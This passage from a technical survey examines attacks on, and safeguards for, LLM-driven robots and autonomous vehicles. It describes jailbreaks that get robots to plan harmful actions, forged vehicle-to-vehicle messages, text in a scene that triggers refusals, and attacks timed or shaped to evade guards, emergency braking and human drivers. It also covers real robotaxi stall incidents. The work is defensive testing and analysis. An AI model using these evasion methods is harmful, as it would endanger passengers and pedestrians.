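4. If the proposed action violates a constraint, the software describes the constraint in words and queries the same model again.

The rules in step 3 have weights, because evidence about a developing hazard is rarely certain:

probability of a set of constraints ∝ exp(sum over all rules of weight × number of matches)

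A match occurs when the recent time steps and the proposed constraints fit the rule. Constraints with more support from heavily weighted rules are therefore more likely to apply.

Step 4 makes GuardAD advisory, because the model's second answer becomes the action. A model that failed to account for a pedestrian in its first answer might fail again despite the reminder.

Zhang's team tested GuardAD on recorded accident situations. Across three driving models, it lowered the average accident rate by 32 percentage points. For DriveLM, the rate fell from 64.1% to 35.6%. These rates are based on GPT-4o's judgements of the models' answers, not on counts of crashes, and GPT-4o also wrote GuardAD's reminders. With Qwen-3 as the judge, the average improvement was slightly larger.

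The table shows what caused DriveLM's accidents in these tests, which involved no attack.

| Cause | Without GuardAD | With GuardAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a traffic rule | 1,395 | 369 | −74% |
| Sudden movement by another road user | 1,316 | 451 | −66% |
| Unsafe decision with neither of these causes | 1,302 | 1,055 | −19% |
| Other, such as a misread scene or an unclear instruction | 2,400 | 1,685 | −30% |

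GuardAD helped most where someone could write the rule down in advance. The last two rows account for 77% of the accidents that remained.

Under three published attacks, DriveLM's accident rate was 81% to 83% without GuardAD and 51% to 53% with it. That is an average reduction of 31 percentage points, although the paper's text gives 23.14%. The results table lists fifteen rates under attack, and each differs from the same system's rate without an attack by a whole number of percentage points. For example, 64.13% becomes 83.13%, 81.13% and 82.13%, and 35.61% becomes 50.61% or 52.61%. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern. The team may have added rounded increases to the original rates, but until someone repeats the test, these figures are weak evidence of how GuardAD performs under attack.

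### Unsafe plans stopped and harmless tasks refused

A robot's own user can also be the attacker. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guard that enforces its rules against such prompts.

RoboGuard uses a separate language model that never receives the user's words. This model reads general rules, such as not harming anyone, together with the robot's current map of places and objects, and writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter region 3". Conventional software checks the robot's plan against these constraints and replaces it if it violates any. The team proved that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, so RoboGuard fails only when the constraints are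 wrong or incomplete. To write the right constraints in some tests, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

The researchers tried to make a robot carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit. The strongest jailbreak succeeded in 92.3% of simulated trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see the guard's internal state and adapt to it succeeded in 5.2%. The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks, but ten is a small sample. A guard that refuses a quarter of harmless tasks would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time.

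A later comparison found much weaker protection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guards in a household simulator with 300 unsafe and 300 safe instructions. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of attacked runs. Harm occurred in 23.9% of attacked runs, compared with 47.7% without a guard. RoboGuard's interventions can explain at most 18 points of that 24-point reduction, so something else in the guarded set-up must account for the rest.

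The two studies may differ because they involve different kinds of harm. Household dangers such as fire and electric shock often depend on how ordinary objects combine, which is hard to cover with a few general rules. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) supports this explanation. When the study placed one ordinary object in the scene, 20.2% of a guarded planner's refusals turned into unsafe plans. This was most likely when the danger arose only from carrying out the instruction in that particular scene.

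Giving a guard more information didn't necessarily help. One learned guard, EMBGuard, let through 33% of attacks when it checked only the instruction's text, but 64% when it also received the camera image. Wang and colleagues also measured how often guards refused harmless tasks and how much delay they added. No single guard was best at all three of protection, usefulness and speed.

### Messages from other vehicles

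Cars may also receive text from each other. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32 critical traffic scenarios, each with four connected cars that described their surroundings and intentions in ordinary language. Sharing this information raised their driving score from 34.72 to 55.94 out of 100. When an attacker altered the messages, the score fell to 30.31, which is lower than without communication.

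SafeCoop checks whether a message contains harmful content, whether it agrees with the receiving car's own perception, and whether it fits other cars' messages and the sender's earlier ones. With these checks, the score under the same attack recovered to 51.27. Against delayed or repeated messages, the score rose only from 42.30 to 46.26, perhaps because an old message was true when the car sent it.

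The researchers measured detection with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

SafeCoop's best F1 score for detecting corrupted senders or channels was 67.32%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged senders or channels that are corrupted, with recall, the share of corrupted ones that the system flags. If the two were equal, about one alarm in three would be false and the system would miss about one corrupted sender or channel in three.

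SafeCoop averages the scores from its three checks, which may explain some of the misses. Each check rates how suspicious a message is from 1 to 5, and the system rejects the message if the average exceeds 2.5. If the content check gives a 5 and the other two each give a 1, the average is 2.33 and the system accepts the message. A designer could instead let any one check reject a message, but this would discard more genuine warnings.

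### A layer that reads no language

Rule-based guards work when the planner describes the scene correctly but chooses badly. In the robotic vehicle test, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle, so a guard given the same description could have rejected the command to proceed. In the tracking task, the sign changed the description, so the system reported a civilian car as the police car. A guard relying on that report would approve following the wrong car.

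GuardAD and RoboGuard both have this limitation. In one of RoboGuard's tests, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The guard let the robot search and added a constraint against the collision only when the person appeared on the map. An attacker who kept the person off the map would also keep the guard from adding the constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that protecting perception requires other safeguards.

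The last layer should therefore use physical measurements from its own sensors. Radar-based emergency braking, for example, can't read a sign or a message. It can also react faster than the planner. DriveLM with GuardAD took 1.77 seconds per decision on a server, and a car at 50 mph travels 40 metres in that time.

Each layer leaves some attacks to the others, and an attacker can use any of them to stop the machine:

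| Layer | What can still get through | How an attacker could stop the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Scene text can only add caution | False information, such as a police marking on the wrong car | A forged warning sign |
| Rules check each action | Hazards missing from the rules or the scene description | A picture of a pedestrian that perception reports as real |
| Physical measurements limit motion | Harm without a collision, such as following the wrong person | A real object in the way or a false sensor signal |

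Stricter guards make such stops easier to cause. When Zhang's team replaced GuardAD's reminders with a forced conservative action, such as stopping, DriveLM's accident rate fell further, from 35.6% to 28.7%. But its driving-quality score dropped from 52.2 to 38.2, below its score of 42.4 with no guard. A picture containing the words "stop look around" made Chang and colleagues' robot arm raise a safety alert and refuse a legitimate task.

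## Choosing what the machine does after an alarm

When a monitor or guard raises an alarm, the machine has to respond, and an attacker who can predict the response may exploit it. The table below lists the six main options from mildest to most severe. The times are rough estimates for a car at 50 mph. They assume five seconds for a lane change and, except in the last row, braking at 2 metres per second squared.

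| Response | Harm it prevents | Harm it can cause | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with more margin | A late reaction to something the car missed | Too little protection if the hazard is real and close | 2 seconds to slow to 40 mph |
| Ignore the suspect sensor | Acting on false readings | Missing objects that only this sensor detects | 0.1 seconds if the other sensors are already in use |
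| Switch to a backup model | Driving on the output of a corrupted model | The same error again, if the backup uses the same data | Under a second if the backup is already running |
| Hand over to a person | Errors in situations the machine can't judge | A late or mistaken decision | 2.5 seconds for an attentive driver, possibly minutes for remote staff |
| Pull over | Driving on with untrusted perception, or blocking a lane | A collision while changing lanes | 16 seconds and a free space |
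| Stop at once | A collision with something ahead | A collision from behind, or stranded passengers | 4 seconds |

The time available depends on the distance to the possible hazard:

time available = (distance to the hazard − distance at which braking must start) ÷ speed

The car in the earlier examples must start braking 46 metres before an obstacle. If the obstacle may be 60 metres away, the car has only 0.6 seconds before it must brake, which is too little time to hand over to a person. A handover that takes 2.5 seconds is possible only if the obstacle is at least 102 metres away. Designers can also combine responses. For example, the car can slow down immediately while it looks for a place to pull over.

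### Where a stop is safe

A needless stop is dangerous on a motorway but only a nuisance in a parking lot. At a railway crossing, a few metres can determine whether a stop is safe. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) mentions an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, that stopped under the crossing gate, just short of the tracks, before a train sped past.

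A drone in flight can't safely switch off its motors. A drone with several rotors can hover, but hovering drains the battery and requires a reliable position estimate, which may itself be under attack. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving until it lands.

A machine needs a different safe state for each setting. A car's map can mark railway tracks, junctions and tunnels as places where the car should not choose to stop. The car needs its position estimate to follow this rule, so an attacker who shifts the estimate can change where the car stops.

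### Holding a car in place

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man crossed in front of it, turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car would not move because he was too close.

The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. According to The Star, Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The software also doesn't let riders take the wheel. After about six minutes, bystanders' cheers distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off.

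A similar attack followed on 9 May. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) records that a Waymo stayed still after a man grabbed its bumper. Two men smashed the windows and climbed on the car with a passenger inside, and remote support declined the passenger's request to move it.

Both were deliberate attacks that exploited a working safety mechanism. They needed no equipment or expertise, so they count as highly feasible under the points system for rating attacks. Waymo, which provided 15 million trips in 2025, calls the January attack a rare occurrence.

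SFist, a San Francisco news site, asks whether the car should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. But the car would need to recognise an attacker. If it mistook a frightened pedestrian for one, it might drive at them, and someone could try to cause that mistake deliberately.

A more limited rule would let the car crawl away in any direction its sensors show to be clear. At walking pace, the car in the earlier examples stops within about 30 centimetres. The rule might help when an attacker is standing on one side of the car, but not when someone is holding the bumper.

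### Boxes beside an empty road

An attacker may not need to be present to make a vehicle stop. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that make a driving planner stop or give up a necessary manoeuvre. The attacker they assume can leave boxes or bicycles beside the road, walk on the pavement or drive another car, but can't tamper with the victim vehicle's software or block its path.

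One flaw was in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Its planner considers a lane passable if, after leaving 0.4 metres between the car and every stationary obstacle, the remaining width is at least 2.11 metres, the width of the car.

Suppose a lane is 2.7 metres wide, and a box stands 5 centimetres outside each edge. The safety buffer around each box extends 35 centimetres into the lane. That leaves 2.0 metres, which is too narrow for the car, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. The boxes are actually 2.8 metres apart, and the car could pass between them with about 34 centimetres to spare on each side.

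Wan's team built a testing program, PlanFuzz, to find such flaws automatically:

1. The testers write a rule for when the planner should not change its decision. For example, the car should continue if all added objects are outside its lane.
2. The program places objects at random within that rule and runs the planner.
3. It measures how close the planner came to changing its decision. In the Apollo example, this could be the remaining lane width minus the car's width.
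4. It keeps the most promising arrangements, varies them and repeats the test.

The team ran PlanFuzz on three planners from Apollo and Autoware, starting from 11,912 situations in eight kinds of driving scenario. It found nine flaws the researchers had not known about. Seven could cause a permanent stop, one could keep the car from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulated attacks, boxes placed off the road or parked bicycles made a car stop permanently on an empty road or at an empty junction.

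PlanFuzz tested hand-written planners because learned ones were still experimental in 2022, so its results are now partly out of date. It measures progress using variables in the planner's code, and a single end-to-end network may have no variable such as "remaining lane width". A tester can still place boxes beside the road and observe whether the car stops, but has less information to guide the search.

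Unnecessary stops remain a problem. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation of workplace injury data from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Sudden braking was the most common cause of injury to their test drivers, and the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there. But SFist reports that Waymo's software has become somewhat more assertive since its first years in San Francisco.

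### Two fleets that stopped without an attacker

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours, but some accounts treat the number of stops as the number of vehicles. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

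The cars' perception mostly worked during this incident, which was not an attack. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before they proceed. From about 5 p.m., the cars sent far more of these requests than usual, and some waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as at dark lights. Even so, SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

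The remote staff had become a common cause of failure for the whole fleet. A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen:

staff needed = requests per minute × minutes per request

Suppose each of 829 cars sends a request every 100 minutes and each answer takes half a minute. Four remote operators can handle that, with no allowance for peaks. If dark traffic lights raise the rate to one request every five minutes, the company needs 83. Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has per remote operator. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that its cars need less confirmation there.

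The failure in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was more abrupt. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road. Nobody was injured, but Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions and riders stranded on an expressway. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

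One Apollo Go rider in Wuhan pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended each call, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. The rider had to phone customer service more than 20 times to get an answer. Apollo Go suspended its service in the city and had resumed it in three districts by 3 August.

The police blamed a "system failure", and none of the published accounts describes an attack. The exact cause is disputed. An earlier article on the same Chinese site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and made a "minimum risk" stop wherever they were. Carscoops cites an unnamed source who says Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop so they could collect data. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government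 had disclosed details.

Either explanation would point to a security weakness. An attacker can target the connection if losing it stops every car, or try to send the stop command if one command can stop the fleet. A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June, addresses the first problem by requiring an automated car to use its own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

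### Continuing on backup perception

Some alarms identify what is wrong precisely enough for the car to replace the damaged part and keep driving. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on a QCar, a small laboratory vehicle that uses a neural network to detect objects.

The vehicle's computer regularly calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the network's files and settings. If an intruder changes a file, the hash no longer matches the stored one. The computer then switches to a backup perception module that the team verified in advance, and restores the original files.

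The team altered the files five times under each test condition, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second, and the system detected every change. In one timed test, detection took 0.030 seconds and restoring the files took another 0.002 seconds. On a separate drive at about 0.33 metres per second, the team altered the software after 10 seconds. The vehicle made no emergency stop and halted correctly at a stop sign 10 seconds later.

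Tsai and colleagues attribute that correct stop to the backup module. But the system switches back to the original network once the hashes match again. If the files were restored as quickly as in the timed test, the original network had been in control for almost ten seconds when the vehicle reached the sign. The drive therefore shows that the vehicle recovered, but it is weaker evidence that the backup module can drive.

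Detection time also depends on when the attack happens. The computer checked the files every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so a change just after a check could go unnoticed for nearly the whole interval. At 50 mph, a car travels 112 metres in 5 seconds.

A hash can't reveal an attack on the sensors, so the team blinded a depth camera with a laser and trained a separate detector to catch the attack. At its best threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 4% of normal samples, which is far too many for a car to stop at every alarm.

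### Matching the response to the risk

A less abrupt approach is to let the strength of the response depend on the danger. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this in a system called RAIL. It combines three warning signs, each rated from 0 to 1:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × steering mismatch) × (1 − 0.4 × collision urgency) × (1 − 0.3 × lidar anomaly)

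Steering mismatch is the difference between the planned curve and the one the car follows. Collision urgency rises as the time to collision falls, and lidar anomaly measures how unusual the sensor's readings are. If the three ratings are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the risk is 0.43.

Above a threshold of 0.3, RAIL selects a protective action, such as limiting speed, steering less sharply or braking, and blends it with the planner's command:

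final command = (1 − α) × planner's command + α × protective command

The authority α rises with the risk. For example, if the planner requests an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the protective action is braking at 3, and α is 0.5, the car brakes at 1. A person can override the result at any time, and RAIL learns from these interventions.

Wasif's team tested RAIL in MetaDrive, the simulator that Chen's team used. In one attack, a phantom obstacle appeared 4 metres ahead of the car for five seconds at a time. With RAIL, the car reached its destination safely in 80% of runs, a person had to take over in 3%, and the car crashed or left the road in 11%. The corresponding figures for the best earlier method were 77%, 17% and 20%. When the attacker altered steering and acceleration commands instead, RAIL's figures were 68%, 37% and 34%.

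In the last set of figures, the rates of safe arrival and of crashes (68% and 34%) add up to 102%, although a run can't end in both. For the best earlier method, they add up to 127%. The two rates may come from different sets of runs, but the paper doesn't explain this. The attack was also easier to defend against because the false commands entered before RAIL's safety layer, which could still correct them. The layer couldn't correct commands that an intruder inserted between it and the brakes.

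RAIL might also respond too weakly to a hidden obstacle. Even the highest lidar rating on its own gives a risk of exactly 0.3, which doesn't exceed the threshold. If the attack removes the obstacle from the readings, collision urgency stays low too. The published tests cover phantom obstacles but not hidden ones.

In these tests, intervening too often made the system perform much worse and prevented few safety failures. When a version was trained without a penalty for intervening, the average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 kilometres per hour and the share of successful runs fell from 85% to 74%. Collisions and lane departures fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 per run.

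### Who may override a protective stop

Current robotaxis give riders limited control. According to Engadget, Waymo and Tesla riders can tell the car to pull over, and Tesla's cars also have a stop button. Zoox has an emergency button that connects riders to support staff, who bring the car to a safe stop. None of these controls would have helped Fulop, whose car had already stopped.

The case for an override is that people can recognise things the software can't. Fulop knew that the man outside was attacking him, and a remote worker could have seen the attack through the car's cameras. A human taxi driver would probably have driven away. Someone also needs to be able to move a stopped car in an emergency. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo briefly blocked an ambulance until a police officer moved the car.

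The case against giving riders this power is that they may be drunk, frightened or threatened by someone in the car, and from the back seat they may not see a child in front of the bumper. Some riders prefer a car that nobody inside can drive. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, whose Waymo was surrounded by five men on e-bikes in Los Angeles, told reporters that a human driver might have panicked and made the situation worse.

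Remote staff are calmer, but they rely on cameras that may be under attack, and their connection may fail. Remote staff can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck at traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. Two rounds of remote help made the problem worse, and a road crew had to come.

A remote centre is also a valuable target. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) quotes US Senator Ed Markey's warning that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that Waymo's staff advise the car but don't take control of it, so the warning overstates what they can do at present. His concern would be much more serious if companies responded to the recent attacks by giving remote staff full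 control.

The best compromise depends on why the car has stopped. If it can't interpret a dark traffic light, a remote worker can supply the missing information. If a person is in its path, the path is still blocked even if the worker knows that the person is hostile. An override should therefore let remote staff choose a manoeuvre, while the car carries it out slowly and keeps its independent emergency braking on. Riders could request a manoeuvre but not command one.

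Each remote command should apply to one car and expire within seconds, so that a stolen account can't move or stop a whole fleet. Police and ambulance crews need a separate way to move a car at the scene, because they may arrive when the remote staff are overloaded. A thief could pose as a police officer to get this access, so it should allow only low speeds and short distances.

### Decision table

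The responses below assume that the car can't quickly tell whether an alarm is genuine. A designer should adjust them to the machine's sensors and surroundings, and rerun the hazard analysis on each one.

| Situation | First response | If that isn't enough | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors disagree, but the road is clear even in the worst case | Slow down and leave more space | Ignore the suspect sensor if the others suffice, or pull over | Hard braking |
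| An obstacle may be within braking distance | Brake at once | Steer away if another sensor shows free space | Waiting for a person to decide |
| Someone has altered the perception software | Switch to an independent backup and slow down | Pull over | Returning to normal speed while the intruder may still have access |
| The car loses its connection on a motorway | Continue with its own systems to the next safe exit | Stop on the shoulder | Stopping in the lane |
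| Many cars request help at once | Let cars proceed where their own sensors suffice | Send the others to parking places | Leaving them in junctions until staff answer |
| An alarm near a railway crossing | Stop well before the tracks, or clear them if already on them | Alert the railway | Stopping on the tracks |
| An alarm on a drone in flight | Hover if the position estimate is reliable | Land at a site chosen in advance | Switching off the motors |
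| An alarm in a parking lot or warehouse | Stop | Call a person | Restarting automatically if the cause is unknown |
| People attack a stationary car | Keep the doors locked, call the police and crawl away if a direction is clear | Stay put, with support staff on the line | Driving at a person |
| A stopped car blocks an ambulance | Move aside under remote guidance | Let emergency crews move it | Requiring remote approval first |

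## Testing the whole system under attack

After choosing defences, monitors and responses, a designer still has to test whether the whole system causes harm when someone attacks it. Most published attack results don't show this, because researchers usually count a model's wrong outputs rather than collisions. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) define a system-level failure as behaviour that deviates from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements. They searched for studies of attacks that cause such failures and kept only 21 of 1,125 candidate papers.

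### Between a wrong output and a crash

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, were among the first to measure the difference. They printed stop signs with published adversarial patterns, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each stretch. They then removed the sign at the same rates from the detections of a simulated car, which also had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot.

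The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5% to 71% of cases, depending on the attack and the detector, but the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to stop, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 metres. The tracker had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake.

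The highest figure, 71.2%, also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five farthest, that detector found nothing even without a pattern. The same calculation for an unmodified sign gives a miss rate of 66.4%.

The original attacks caused no violations, but this result may overstate the car's safety. The simulation removed detections at random, whereas a real pattern that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, and a tracker has more trouble following a sign through consecutive misses. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, the violation rate rose by around 70%, which must mean percentage points because the original rate was zero.

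The rest of the system can also make an error worse. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked Apollo's camera in a simulator. At long range, the lidar detected vehicles but not pedestrians, and the fusion software was slow to accept a pedestrian that only the camera had found. The attack therefore needed to alter only 14 consecutive camera frames (about a second) to cause an accident with a pedestrian, compared with 48 for a vehicle.

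### Complete driving agents in CARLA

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving. Its Leaderboard is a public competition for driving agents, which are complete programs that turn sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code for the main attacks. All three use cameras but not lidar. The attacker knew the vision model but not the rest of the agent, and could place one fixed patch in the scene.

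Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. In the tests on TCP, the car drove past a patch of random noise and a patch that the team had optimised without correcting for the simulator's lighting. In all three repeats, it stopped only at the corrected patch.

Two patches, one designed to steer the car into the opposite lane and the other to make it miss a right turn, failed. Both changed the direction that TCP's model predicted but hardly changed the steering command. TCP and NEAT have a rule that compares the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point.

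The team then switched off TCP's rule, and the car left its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its rule, probably because of its PID controller, a standard formula that turns the planned path into steering commands. When the team replaced the model's prediction with a constant wrong direction, NEAT also left its lane, but only with the rule off. Switching parts off one at a time is a good way to learn which one is preventing an attack from affecting the car.

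The GPS rule doesn't help against a stopping attack because it corrects only the car's direction. Earlier research found that such rules also cause errors in ordinary driving, and an attacker who can falsify GPS could use the rule to attack the car.

These results are encouraging for designers who put simple checks after a learned model, but they come from two places in one simulated town and from agents published in 2021 and 2022. The team also turned off lighting effects on the patches, which made them easier to reproduce faithfully than printed ones. The detailed steering results cover TCP and NEAT but not Rails, which would have been a useful comparison because it has no GPS input.

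### A test plan

The following order lets a team separate the effect of the attack from the effects of the defences:

1. Write down which safety violation counts, such as touching another vehicle or crossing a stop line. Definitions vary more than the words suggest. Jha and colleagues counted an accident whenever the car's safety margin fell below 4 metres, because their simulator halted at closer distances.
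2. Run every scenario without an attack and without the new defences. This gives the number of violations that happen anyway, such as the 12 crashes in 120 unattacked runs of OpenPilot.
3. Run the same scenarios with the attack and no defence. If the attack causes few violations here, it can't show whether a defence works.
4. Add each defence alone, then all of them together. Keep the starting conditions the same, so that each run has a counterpart, and log the output of every stage from detector to brakes.
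5. Give the attacker the design, code and thresholds of the defences, and time to build a new attack. Then repeat step 4.
6. Remove the attack, leave the defences on, and count the needless stops, delays and collisions they cause.

Steps 2 and 3 need separate counts for each kind of violation. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacked driving models that explain their decisions in words, reports that an attack on an already unstable car can prevent one failure and cause another. The total number of violations might then stay the same even though the attack changed the outcome of many runs.

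Step 6 usually takes the most driving. A few hundred short runs may be enough to show whether a defence stops a known attack, but they won't reveal false alarms that occur once in a thousand hours.

### Attackers who choose their moment

Jha's team built RoboTack, malware that alters a car's live camera images. A small neural network predicts how much room the car would have left after an attack of a given length, and the malware attacks when that prediction is low enough. It shifts the apparent position of a vehicle or pedestrian by no more than the detector's ordinary error, so the tracker treats the shift as noise.

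The best-known result is that RoboTack caused 33 times as many forced emergency stops as random attacks. Those random attacks ran in a different traffic scenario, however, and also chose their target and type of deception at random. A fairer comparison changes only the timing and duration:

| | Everything random, other scenario | Random timing | Chosen timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 2.3% of 131 runs | 27.0% of 851 runs | 75.2% of 851 runs |
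| Accidents | 0 of 131 runs | 5.1% of 568 runs | 52.6% of 568 runs |

Chosen timing therefore made emergency braking about three times as common and accidents about ten times as common.

### Attacks shaped to avoid the safety mechanisms

An attacker can also choose the size of the error. Zhou and colleagues designed their attack on OpenPilot to keep changes in the image and in the car's motion small, so that neither the driver nor the safety mechanisms would react in time. They compared it with a standard gradient-based attack that started at equally well-chosen moments.

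Without interventions, the standard attack caused a hazard in 53.4% of runs and the shaped attack in 100%. With a simulated driver, command limits and emergency braking, the standard attack never succeeded, because the driver always noticed it. The shaped attack still succeeded in 82.6% of runs when emergency braking used the same camera that was under attack. When braking used an independent camera, it activated in every run, but too late in nearly half.

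More access didn't make the attacker more successful. When the team falsified the acceleration commands directly, the emergency braking system still received the true distance, and the attack succeeded only 20.3% of the time. A designer who tested only that attack would conclude that emergency braking with a shared camera works well.

The 82.6% success rate depends heavily on the simulated driver, who intervenes when the average change to the image exceeds 15%. The rate falls to 20.4% with a threshold of 1% and to zero with a threshold of 0.5%. The team's study of 30 people suggests that the changes are almost imperceptible, so the high threshold may be realistic. But when a result depends on an assumption about people, a test report should show how the result changes as that assumption varies.

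### Attackers who react to the car

In the CARLA tests, the patch couldn't change once it was in place. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put a screen on the back of a car that drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. A rear camera watches the victim, and software calculates the correction needed to bring it onto the attacker's route:

steering correction = −(a × distance from the route + b × heading error)

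Here a and b are fixed weights. The screen then displays whichever of five patches comes closest to producing that correction. If the victim doesn't turn sharply enough, the next correction requires a stronger patch.

The attack diverted TCP to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes, and did equally well against SimLingo, an agent built on a vision-language model. Some of the failures were simulator crashes. TCP had resisted every fixed steering patch in the earlier study, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Sun's team used a newer version of CARLA and doesn't say whether TCP's GPS rule was active. Anyone relying on that rule as a defence should repeat the attack with it on and off.

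The team also tried a defence that smooths sharp textures in the image. With it, successful diversions fell from 13 of 14 routes to 9. The attack failed on the other five routes, but it had also failed on one of them without the defence. On the remaining four, the victim completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off. Most of the apparent protection therefore depends on how much of the route the victim had to complete for the attack to count as successful.

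### What to measure

No single number covers both safety and usefulness, so a team needs at least these five:

| Metric | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Runs with a given violation ÷ all runs | Near misses |
| Minimum time to collision | Shortest value in each run | Lane departures |
| False interventions per hour | Needless braking, stops and handovers ÷ hours driven without an attack | How dangerous each one was |
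| Time to recover | Time from the end of the attack until speed, gap and lane position are normal again | Harm during the attack |
| Task completion | Share of runs that reach the right destination in time | Dangerous driving on the way |

The test software must calculate the minimum time to collision from the vehicles' true positions. If it uses the car's own perception instead, a successful distance attack makes the result look safer. Cars that crash never recover, so the team should report them separately instead of just dropping them from the average recovery time.

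Task completion belongs on the list because a count of crashes would have missed that Sun's attack took most passengers to the wrong place. The diverted cars ran no red lights and braked hard less than half as often as cars that drove the same routes normally, though they failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs.

Combined scores can also mislead. The CARLA Leaderboard's driving score, which *AD$^2$* (2026) uses to compare attacks on two other agents, is:

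driving score = percentage of the route completed × infraction penalty

Running a stop sign multiplies a car's score by 0.8, so a car that runs one and finishes the route scores 80, while a car that stops safely halfway for an object that isn't there scores 50. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore reports cars that an attack blocks separately from cars that it sends off the road or the route.

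### No accidents in 120 runs

Suppose a car completes 120 attacked runs without an accident. If the true accident rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹²⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. For n runs:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 120 runs, p is about 2.5%. The approximation is slightly too high for very small samples, so the table gives the exact value for ten runs.

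| Runs without an accident | Highest plausible accident rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 2.5% is high if the attacker can keep trying. If a patch on the asphalt causes an accident for one passing car in 40, the chance of at least one accident among the next hundred cars is 92%.

Repeated runs may also add little information. If a team repeats 12 situations ten times each and the simulator gives nearly the same result every time, the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to 120, and the highest plausible rate is about 22%. Varying the speed, weather, road and traffic provides more information than repeating the same drive.

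The same calculation applies to false interventions. If a system runs for ten hours without one, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per hour, or roughly one every three hours.

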